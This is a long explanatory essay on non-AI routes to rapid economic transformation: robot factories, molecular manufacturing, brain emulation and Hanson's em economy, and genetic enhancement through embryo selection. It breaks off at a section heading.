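| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
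| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month figure for humanoids is a poor guide to the future because production started from almost nothing. Most humanoids also can't do much useful work, so customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Manufacturers have been more optimistic. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Tesla alone planned to make 5,000 humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026.

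Todd put the price of a typical humanoid robot at about $100,000 in early 2025. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for around $13,500, and that Tesla aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000.

Todd wrote that robots barely had the dexterity of a toddler. By August 2026, Binder could cite robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Those tasks are still much simpler than repairing a furnace or wiring a power station, and construction and machinery would make up more than a third of output in the fastest-growing economy he describes.

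Binder thinks robots mainly lack good control, not hardware. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through them today, so machines can do skilled work when competently directed. The argument is strong for many jobs, though these machines are specialised and their operators can work slowly. Hands may still be a hardware problem. Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière calculate that hands this complex could triple the number of precision gearboxes each robot needs.

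Gearboxes are already the scarcest component. A simple humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes, which drive joints such as the thighs, and the world makes about 3 million a year. That supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year even if all of them went to humanoids. A new factory takes at best six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more in the West.

Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they think, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would take a long time to replace them. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots building robots, which would matter only after the first few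 waves of production.

### Superintelligence or competent control

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. Computer work is easier to automate than physical work because there is more data on how people do it and mistakes don't cause physical damage. AI developers can also run millions of copies of a new model at once, whereas making millions of robots would take years. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts the same order but a larger role for superintelligence, which solves robotics before the industrial explosion begins.

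These are reasons to expect superintelligence to come first, but they don't show that robot factories need it. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because those jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. The economy could then grow by making more of the same machines, without any new ideas. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, needs a steady supply of discoveries. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill also think the case for a self-improving loop is stronger for industry than for software.

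Human-level AI would be enough, then, if it could do nearly all the work. Binder allows for people still doing some of it. If they had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow about twentyfold before it ran short of people. But those workers would have to learn the remaining jobs, which might be the hardest. Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The likelihood depends mostly on when AI can control robots well enough. Superintelligence might bring that forward by decades, or human engineers might solve the problem first.

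Computing power does have to grow along with the rest of the loop, but it is a small part of the total. Binder uses the same estimate of the brain's computing power as Erdil and Besiroglu. On that estimate, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could control about 30 robots at once. Data centres then make up only 0.5 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy. If robots needed ten times as much computing power and cost ten times as much to build, the economy would still double in about two years.

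Chips could be a bottleneck even if they are a small share of the cost, as microchips were for NASA's lunar factory. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* cites an industry projection that capacity for the most advanced chips will grow by 14 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over five years. AI can't do much to shorten some steps in adding capacity, such as curing concrete and testing how long equipment lasts. A commenter on Binder's series thought chips might well hold back growth by the fourth doubling. Binder doubted it, because an economy could put far more of its resources into chip factories, but he said he hadn't looked into it in detail.

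A fixed stock of chips would limit the number of robots, as it would limit other AI workers, but the limit could be high. On Binder's figures, a million servers could run 30 million robots day and night, which would do the work of about 120 million people, compared with the 15 million employed in American manufacturing. Once the robots reached that limit, factories could still add machines simple enough to need very little computing.

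## Molecular manufacturing

Even by optimistic estimates, robot factories would take about a year to double. Molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology in which machines build products by placing molecules with atomic precision, could in theory cut this to hours. The engineer K. Eric Drexler has developed the idea since 1981, and it became the standard example of a sharp transition without superintelligence.

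### Building by positioning molecules

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let random motion bring them together. Drexler proposed that a machine could instead press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a growing structure, so that it bonds there and nowhere else. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he called such a machine an assembler. According to Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, he expected assemblers to "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". (Drexler co-founded the institute.)

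The book also described how microscopic assemblers that copied themselves from surrounding material might consume all life on Earth. This danger, known as "grey goo", became more famous than the proposal.

*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis, described a factory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest devices join molecules into tiny parts, and conveyors carry these to larger arms, which join them into bigger and bigger parts until the product is large enough to hold. Computers direct each step. The factory consists of the same kinds of parts it makes, so it could build another factory if given the right instructions, raw materials and energy.

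In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued for such factories over microscopic replicators. A free-roaming replicator has to find its own fuel, process its own raw materials and carry its own instructions, all inside a microscopic body. A desktop factory can leave those jobs to separate machines, and it can't move around on its own. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler called the goal "atomically precise manufacturing", because "nanotechnology" had come to include products such as improved sun cream.

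### Why small machines work fast

A part moving at one metre per second travels a metre in a second and a micrometre in a millionth of a second. In letters printed in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Drexler wrote that moving parts a million times smaller work a million times as often, and that a factory's output per kilogram rises by the same factor.

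Suppose a robot arm one metre long handles a thousandth of its own weight every 10 seconds. It takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to handle its whole weight. A copy one micrometre long, handling the same fraction with each movement, takes a hundredth of a second.

Molecules can't shrink along with the machine, so the smallest devices need a separate calculation. Drexler expected them to perform about a million steps a second. A device of 100 million atoms that placed two carbon atoms at each step would handle its own mass in 50 seconds. A one-gram device working at the same rate would need about 800 million years to do the same. This is why Robert Freitas, in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), expected the first assembler to be very slow, since he thought it would be a large modified microscope.

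A desktop factory would spend most of its time joining large parts. According to the website Nanotechnology Now, proponents claim that a complete system could copy itself in a few hours, even at human scale. If copying took four hours, the number of factories would double six times a day, and a single one-kilogram factory would become about a million tonnes of factories in five days.

Energy supply would limit this growth before factory design did. If making a kilogram of product takes 100 megajoules, a factory that makes its own weight every four hours would use about 7 kilowatts per kilogram of its weight. A million tonnes of these factories would use 7 terawatts, about twice the average output of all the world's power stations. Further growth would depend on how fast the factories could build their own power supply. A solar panel that weighed 100 grams and produced an average of 40 watts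 per square metre would take about three days to generate the 10 megajoules used to make each square metre, compared with about a year for today's panels to generate the energy used to make them. Growth could still be extremely fast, provided that people or robots installed the panels.

### A singularity without superintelligence

Once engineers have designed a molecular manufacturing system, no part of it has to be intelligent. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, founded in 2002 to prepare for molecular manufacturing, argued in a 2005 article carried by IEET, a technology think tank, that the technology could be dangerously disruptive whether or not smarter-than-human intelligence was close. The group warned of "nano-anarchy" and "nano-tyranny". It didn't claim to know when AI would match people. Vinge would not have called such disruption a singularity, but it could still be transformative.

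The center also thought that molecular manufacturing might produce growth in computing rather than depend on it. In *Vinge's Singularity*, Treder (2008) suggested that nanofactories could build devices the size of a grain of sand, each as powerful as a supercomputer, and network millions of them, which would supply the hardware for superintelligence. He added that nobody knew what software superintelligence would need.

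Cheap manufacturing might do less for economic growth than the doubling times suggest. A reader commenting on *Coming soon (or not)*, a 2008 post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, put the capital cost of manufacturing at about 5 percent of American output and argued that removing it would give the economy a one-time boost comparable to the one from information technology in the 1990s. The comment gives no source for the figure, but its reasoning resembles the weak-links argument. Manufacturing is roughly a tenth of American output. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, with an elasticity of substitution of one-half, making all of it free raises total output by only about 11 percent.

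Another reader replied that nanofactories would also make solar power very cheap, so their effects would spread well beyond manufacturing. This objection is reasonable, because the formula holds only if the rest of the economy stays the same. But nursing, teaching and building would still need people, or robots with good enough control software. A nanofactory could make a robot's body in an afternoon, but it wouldn't provide that software. Without AI, molecular manufacturing could therefore multiply the output of physical goods much faster than total output.

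Weapons are an exception. Drexler wrote in 2003 that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would amount to "unilateral disarmament". The atomic bomb overturned the balance of power before any change appeared in growth figures, and a country that could make a million drones in a week might do the same.

### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

The best-known critic of the proposal was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he wrote, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

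Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules. The atoms in these molecules stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, so they don't need to be controlled separately. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in cells) already direct chemistry without fingers.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water. Living things can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon, so a machine that relied on enzymes couldn't either. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

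Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would move the molecules, which in ordinary chemistry move randomly through a liquid. Holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules from meeting. If an arrangement gave the wrong product, the designer could change the angle, the molecules or the neighbouring atoms, or build something else.

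In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but seldom the one you want. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

This was a better objection than the one about fingers, and Drexler's general principles couldn't answer it. Smalley had once been more favourable. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* quotes him as saying that Drexler's picture of a mechanical robot assembler "almost certainly will work" above a scale of one nanometre. They therefore disagreed mainly about what happens below one nanometre, where molecules bond, and about how many different bonds a machine could make at that scale, which only experiments could settle.

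### Thermal motion and sticky surfaces

Richard Jones accepted that nanoscale machines were possible but doubted they would look like Drexler's. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he explained why a design that works at human scale fails at the nanoscale. Surrounding molecules constantly jostle the machine, making its parts bend and shake. Water is effectively very thick at that scale, and surfaces attract each other so strongly that the machine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

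Drexler had used living cells as evidence that molecular machines can work. Richard Jones replied that cells work because evolution has adapted them to conditions at the molecular scale. Proteins are soft, change shape as they work and use random motion to assemble themselves. He thought rigid gears and bearings broke no physical law but worked against these conditions and were "the least likely to deliver results".

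Richard Jones's argument is convincing for a miniature submarine in a blood vessel but less convincing for a sealed factory, where a vacuum removes the water, stiff materials bend less, and cooling reduces the shaking. The futurist Michael Anissimov made a similar point in the comments on Jones's post, suggesting that nanofactories could make sturdier medical robots for use in the body.

Richard Jones answered that cold and vacuum are expensive. Cooling a machine to 77 kelvin with liquid nitrogen only halves the size of its thermal vibrations. Some industries use either an extreme vacuum or the much lower temperatures of liquid helium, but he couldn't think of one that used both. Anissimov thought a factory that automatically made solar cells and more factories could pay for its own refrigeration. That would depend on how fast the factory worked, which nobody had measured.

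### What the National Research Council could not predict

The United States Congress asked for an independent judgement, which a National Research Council committee gave in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of American nanotechnology research. The committee said that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but found that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions the proposed factories could carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. Theorists could calculate these, but there were too few experiments to show whether the calculations were right.

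A computer model can show that a finished part would hold together without showing how to make it. The tools needed to build the first part would themselves need atomic precision, and they didn't exist. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket, written decades before anyone could build a suitable rocket. It recommended funding researchers who could run experiments linked to the theory.

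The committee also explained why complex products need more than self-assembly, in which molecules join without outside guidance. Simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so a product with enough parts will almost always contain an error. Factories and cells solve this problem by restricting how parts can move and discarding defective ones.

It mentioned that chip makers might also reach atomic precision by continuing to shrink the features on their chips. Those features were then 90 nanometres wide. If their width kept halving every five years, they would be the size of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046.

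### What exists in 2026

The early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected it to be helping fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. Nobody has built a nanofactory, or even a device that can make one of its own parts. But the closest thing to an assembler is a modified microscope, which is the form Freitas predicted for the first machine.

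CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, built an inverted scanning tunnelling microscope. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and detects atoms from a tiny electric current. In the inverted version, molecules standing upright on a surface act as the tips, and a flat silicon chip moves above them. Each molecule has three legs and carries two carbon atoms, capped by an iodine atom that keeps the carbon atoms from reacting too soon.

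Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they use such a molecule to build on the chip:

1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip's surface, which leaves two reactive spots.
2. They knock the iodine off the molecule with a voltage, away from the building site.
3. They line up the exposed carbon pair with the spots and switch the voltage off.
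4. They bring the chip closer until the carbon bonds to it, then pull back. The pair breaks away from the molecule and stays on the chip.

They placed nine pairs of carbon atoms (18 atoms) in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already on the chip, making a chain of four carbon atoms. The table shows how often each step worked in a sequence that builds two such chains side by side.

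| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, the whole sequence would work about 70 percent of the time. Longer sequences would fail far more often. With 93 percent success at each step, a part needing 100 steps would come out perfect roughly once in a thousand attempts. To have even odds of making a perfect part in a million steps, the machine would need an error rate below one in 1.4 million, unless it could find and repair its mistakes.

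The work is also slow. Cowie and colleagues move the chip closer by 50 trillionths of a metre at a time and take a new image after each move. They use each molecule only once. If placing a pair took ten minutes, the process would be 600 million times slower than Drexler's million steps a second. They work at 4 kelvin, in an extreme vacuum.

These results still answer part of Smalley's objection, because the reactions are precise and need neither an enzyme nor a liquid. But the list of reactions remains very short. The company can place carbon pairs and remove single hydrogen or silicon atoms, but it hasn't built a solid three-dimensional object or a moving part. The results come from preprints by the company, which hopes to sell the technology, and Freitas is a co-author, so independent replication would be valuable.

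Softer methods have produced much larger structures, as Richard Jones expected. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, short strands of DNA fold a long one into a planned shape about 100 nanometres across. Billions of copies can form at once in a single test tube. But designers control positions in these shapes only to within several nanometres, and they can't choose where each chemical bond goes. DNA machines can also be slow. A walking robot from Lulu Qian's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, described in 2017, took about five minutes for each six-nanometre step.

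A bacterial ribosome is much faster, adding up to about 20 amino acids a second with roughly one error per several thousand. At that speed it takes about 19 minutes to produce its own mass in protein. This shows that a molecular machine can work fast enough to support rapid self-copying at room temperature and without intelligence, though not that one can do the same with diamond or silicon.

### Design effort or physical obstacle

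The experiments in Ottawa give some support to the view that only a lack of design work, which AI could supply, is holding molecular manufacturing back. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) first used the carbon-carrying molecule on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The team could build a particular structure only if it took about five steps or fewer. When Cowie and colleagues prepared the surface with hydrogen, the same molecule put its carbon in the intended place 93 percent of the time.

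Blue and colleagues also designed a different molecule for removing silicon. They replaced a germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond that had been breaking, and shortened the molecule's legs. It removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, though after 100 successes the true failure rate at 77 kelvin could still be almost 4 percent. Drexler had said designers would make changes like these when a reaction went wrong, and human chemists made them without a superintelligence.

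Better design couldn't have replaced the experiments, though. In the original molecule, the bond that has to break and the bond that has to hold differ in calculated strength by less than 1 percent. The calculation was too crude to predict reliably which would break, so the chemists had to test it. An AI using the same methods would have had the same problem. It might develop more accurate methods, or run thousands of microscopes day and night and learn from the results, but someone would have to build the microscopes.

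AI has already made soft molecular machines easier to design. David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. This progress may matter for Drexler's goal as well as for its rivals, because Drexler's first paper proposed starting with protein engineering, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *The hard limits of hard nanotech* points out. Designed proteins could build slightly stiffer machines, which could then build even stiffer ones.

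Other obstacles may be physical. Nobody knows whether rigid parts can slide past one another at a million cycles a second without sticking or overheating, or whether reactions that work at 77 kelvin will work at room temperature. If a factory needed deep cold and managed only a thousand steps a second, our 100-million-atom device would take 14 hours instead of 50 seconds to handle its own mass. That would still be fast enough to transform manufacturing. At one step a second it would take about a year and a half, and molecular manufacturing would be no faster than ordinary robot factories.

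Running a nanofactory wouldn't require superintelligence or growing compute, because most of its devices would repeat the same few motions and a simple controller could direct many at once. Inventing a nanofactory might require one or the other. It took 45 years to get from Drexler's first paper to a pattern of 18 carbon atoms, although few people worked on the problem for most of that time. A device of 100 million atoms has more than five million times as many. Even if the largest structure that chemists could build doubled in size every two years, reaching that size would take about another 45 years.

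A large workforce of human-level AI researchers could probably shorten that considerably, and superintelligence might shorten it further. Since many forecasters expect such AI well before 2070, molecular manufacturing is more likely to speed up a transition that AI has started than to start one itself. It would drive change independently if AI progress stalled for decades while chemists continued to make progress, or if someone found a much quicker route from proteins to rigid machines.

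## Brain emulation: copied human minds

Brain emulation, often called uploading, means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody would have to design a mind, because the model would copy one that had already evolved. If emulations worked and were cheap to run, one good engineer could be copied millions of times to form a workforce, with no copy cleverer than the original.

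### Scanning, translating and running a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the standard plan, following a workshop in Oxford. The first step is a scan that destroys the brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres can be less than 50 nanometres wide, so the workshop's consensus was that the slices needed to be 50 nanometres thick and the images needed a resolution of 5 nanometres within each slice.

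The second step is to turn the images into a model. Software would correct distortions, trace each nerve cell (neuron) from slice to slice, and find the synapses, where neurons connect. It would then have to work out how strongly each synapse acts and how each type of neuron responds. That may be the hardest part, because electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry.

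The third step is to run the model, updating every part of it many times a second. An emulation also needs a body, either simulated or robotic, and something to see and touch. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual world would take several hundred trillion operations a second, far fewer than running the brain model would.

Sandberg and Bostrom think people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, provided they knew how its small parts behave. But emulation works only if details below some scale can be left out. A program can imitate an old computer by reproducing its logic, because the exact electric currents don't affect the results. In turbulent water, by contrast, tiny movements affect large ones, so a simulation has to include the tiny ones. They accept that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent water in this way.

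### Why the compute estimates differ so much

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. The table gives some of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running one human brain at normal speed. The earlier dates come from extending the trend in supercomputers, and the later dates from extending the trend in ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Expected date of hardware |
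|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Arrangement of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2063–2119 |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

Each estimate multiplies the number of parts by the calculations per part and the updates per second. Between the first row and the last, the parts increase from 10¹³ to 10²⁵, the calculations for each from 1 to 1,000, and the updates from 100 a second to 10¹⁵. Together these make a difference of 10²⁸. (For individual neurons, their figures actually multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸.)

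Most of the workshop's participants expected the answer to lie between the second and fourth rows, a ten-million-fold range. Frontier, an American supercomputer, was the first to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second, in 2022, three years after the optimistic date. So the hardware for one emulation may already exist, but only if modelling the firing of individual neurons is enough.

### Hanson's emulation economy

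The economist Robin Hanson has done the most to work out what cheap emulations would do to an economy. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), begins with a model that covers any machine able to replace a worker, including an emulation:

Y = A · L^0.25 · K^0.5 · M^0.02

In the model, output depends on technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital. Labour includes both people and machines that can replace them. At first those machines would cost more than their work is worth, so nobody builds any, and wages rise with output. Once computers are cheap enough to make machine workers profitable, investors keep adding them until wages fall to the cost of running one. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

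Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 34.7 percent a year. Before machine workers, output grows by

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent a year.

Afterwards machines supply nearly all the labour, so the 0.25 for labour moves to computers:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent a year.

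The doubling time of output falls from 16 years to 18 months. It falls only to 27 months if customers still insist on human service for some jobs, so that people keep a share of 0.05.

Almost all of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If prices stayed constant, the second formula would give growth of only 4.3 percent a year. The economy could still buy more computers, but Hanson deliberately assumed diminishing returns, so doubling every input raises output only 1.7-fold.

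In another version, computers get cheaper because manufacturers learn from making them. Growth then accelerates without limit if the human share falls from 0.25 to 0.24. Nobody can measure shares that precisely, so this version is a poor guide to when growth would accelerate, but it shows how a growing economy could produce the cheaper computing that further growth depends on.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, applies standard economics to a world in which emulations, or "ems", are the first cheap human-level AI. The argument has four steps:

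1. Companies scan people at the peak of their careers and keep the most productive. Most ems are eventually copies of fewer than a thousand people.
2. An em learns a job once, and its owner can then copy it, skills included, a million times. Each further worker costs only the hardware, energy and cooling.
3. If a job pays more than that, someone makes another copy to take it. Once about 1,000 people's scans compete for work, almost all wages fall to within about four times the cost of running an em.
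4. Factories can now make workers as fast as they make other capital, so the whole economy can expand at the speed of its factories.

Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks. He bases this on how long factories take to produce their own mass, and on his finding that each era of growth in history was faster than the one before. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives his baseline as at least one doubling a month. Two years of monthly doublings would multiply output by about 17 million. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that the change could happen within five years once it began, and that the em era might last only a year or two.

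Humans would lose their jobs almost immediately. They could still grow rich as a group if they owned a steady share of the capital, but anyone without savings or insurance would have little to live on.

### Fast minds and superintelligence

Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster than a person, so it does a year's thinking in under nine hours. This is what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a mind that is faster than a human's but not different in quality. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about 2,700 years to plan an escape for every day that passed for the jailers.

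In an email discussion collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge said that the most conservative kind of uploading "gives only weak superhumanity". He thought the uploads themselves would not become much greater, though outsiders would still see something superhuman. This seems right, because a team of the world's best physicists that did a century of work in five weeks would be superintelligent judged by its results, even if no member ever had a thought that a human physicist couldn't have.

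Hanson's growth forecast doesn't depend on that speed, though. He expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, so the hardware for one em at a thousand times human speed could instead run a thousand at normal speed and supply the same amount of labour. He also argued in the 1998 discussion that growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran no faster, and that much faster computers had barely affected growth.

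Speed probably matters more for invention than for ordinary production. A thousand people can't finish a proof in a thousandth of the time if each step depends on the last. Slowing every emulation to human speed would therefore delay some discoveries, but it wouldn't stop companies from copying accountants and machine operators.

### Other AI first

Emulation might also arrive too late to cause the transition. Sandberg and Bostrom list AI among the technologies that could overtake it, and note that partial results from brain research would be useful for AI. Engineers who learned how the brain recognises objects could use the method without copying anyone's brain.

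Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, other AI would be less than halfway to human ability. That looks doubtful in 2026, because companies already use language models heavily in programming and research, and nobody has produced a faithful emulation of even a worm. If other AI reaches human ability first, most of Hanson's economic argument still applies, because his 2001 model requires only a machine that can do a person's job. His predictions about clans of identical workers would be less useful.

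### Physical production

A commenter on Econlib (2016) defended the monthly doubling on the grounds that an em needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection. But people or robots have to make all of these, and robot factories are expected to double more slowly. Forethought estimates about a year for the first doubling, and Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates four to eight months.

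Those estimates are more convincing than Hanson's few weeks because they include what factories need to buy. A factory's mass is a poor measure of how quickly it can reproduce, since a kilogram of chip-making equipment takes far more work to produce than a kilogram of car. At one doubling every four months, an em economy would grow 64-fold in two years, which is much slower than Hanson predicts but far faster than any growth in history.

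### Worms, flies and mice

In 1986, biologists published the wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that biologists still lacked detailed measurements of how these neurons behave electrically. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. Signals often spread differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons release chemicals that affect cells they aren't directly connected to.

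In 2024 Dorkenwald and colleagues published *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, a map of a whole fruit fly brain with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people then spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a working model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts. Most of the predictions they checked matched experiments. This is impressive for such a crude model, but they tested only feeding and grooming circuits, and the model can't learn.

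Another approach is to use machine learning to estimate what the wiring doesn't show. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) describes a model built from the known connections, with the unknown properties adjusted until it could detect movement in videos. The model's activity then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. But the result is a model of a typical fly, and an emulation has to reproduce a particular individual.

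*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) reports the largest mammalian result so far. The researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contained more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. This let them compare many neurons' activity with their connections. The sample is roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse brain and a millionth of a human one.

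*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, reassesses the 2008 roadmap. It makes recording the activity of living neurons one of three core requirements, along with mapping their connections and building models. That change fits the results from worms, where a wiring map alone was not enough for emulation. According to the report, the cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm to roughly $100 for a recent zebrafish larva.

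### The distance to a human brain

At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Correcting the map would take about 20 million person-years if each neuron took as much work as it did for the fly. That estimate is probably too low, because human neurons are much larger than a fly's. Better software could reduce both figures enormously, and AI does this kind of work well.

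Scale may be an easier problem to fix than missing information. Nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain, so scientists would have to infer most of the neurons' properties from dead tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing emulation by training an animal, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation remembers the training. Nobody has reported doing this, even with an insect. Until someone does, it is uncertain whether a scan captures the skills that would make copying a person worthwhile.

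### Copies on a fixed stock of chips

Superintelligence might help solve these problems sooner, but Hanson's economy wouldn't need it once emulations worked. The economy would still need a lot of hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu's price of $15,000 for 10¹⁵ operations a second implies a hardware cost of $15 million for an emulation that needs 10¹⁸, and $150 billion for one that needs 10²². If computing power per dollar keeps growing 35% a year, the cost would fall to $150,000 in about 15 years for the cheaper emulation and about 46 years for the more expensive one.

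Suppose the world stopped adding chips at ten million, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they could run one emulation that tracked the electrical state of every part of each neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to need more detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet know what they can leave out. If modelling each neuron's firing turned out to be enough, the same chips could run 10,000 emulations. Even 10,000 copies of the best engineer alive would barely enlarge a world workforce of more than three billion. If the world instead had enough chips for ten billion emulations, the workforce could more than triple before the limit on chips held it back.

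## Enhanced human intelligence through genetics and brain interfaces

Genetic enhancement would raise intelligence in living brains, which don't run on chips. It therefore lets us consider whether greater-than-human intelligence would cause a sharp transition without growth in computing. Brain emulation, discussed earlier, is the reverse case, because it would copy minds of ordinary human ability and every copy would need chips. Vinge's routes to greater-than-human intelligence included both biological improvement of the brain and close links between people and computers.

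### How embryo selection works

A clinic performing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) combines eggs and sperm in a laboratory and can then read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo. Intelligence depends partly on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. An embryo's polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants it carries. To select for intelligence, the clinic implants the embryo with the highest score.

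Siblings have different scores because each inherits a random half of each parent's DNA. In the model that Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, use, the variance of the score among one couple's embryos is half its variance in the whole population. IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If a polygenic score explains a share R of the variance in IQ, the average gain from choosing the best embryo is

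gain = 15 × √(R/2) × m.

Here m is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of n random draws from a bell curve falls, on average. The table gives the gain in IQ points for three values of R.

| Embryos | m | R = 4.3% | R = 12% | R = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
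| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 | 11.9 | 24.3 |

Going from 10 embryos to 100 raises the gain by only 63 percent. An eleventh embryo has one chance in 11 of beating the first ten, but a hundred-and-first has only one chance in 101 of beating the first hundred, and it usually wins by less. (Karavani and colleagues say that 1,000 embryos would give about 1.7 times the gain from ten. That comes from a rougher formula, and the figures above give 2.1 times.)

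### From the 2014 projections to real scores

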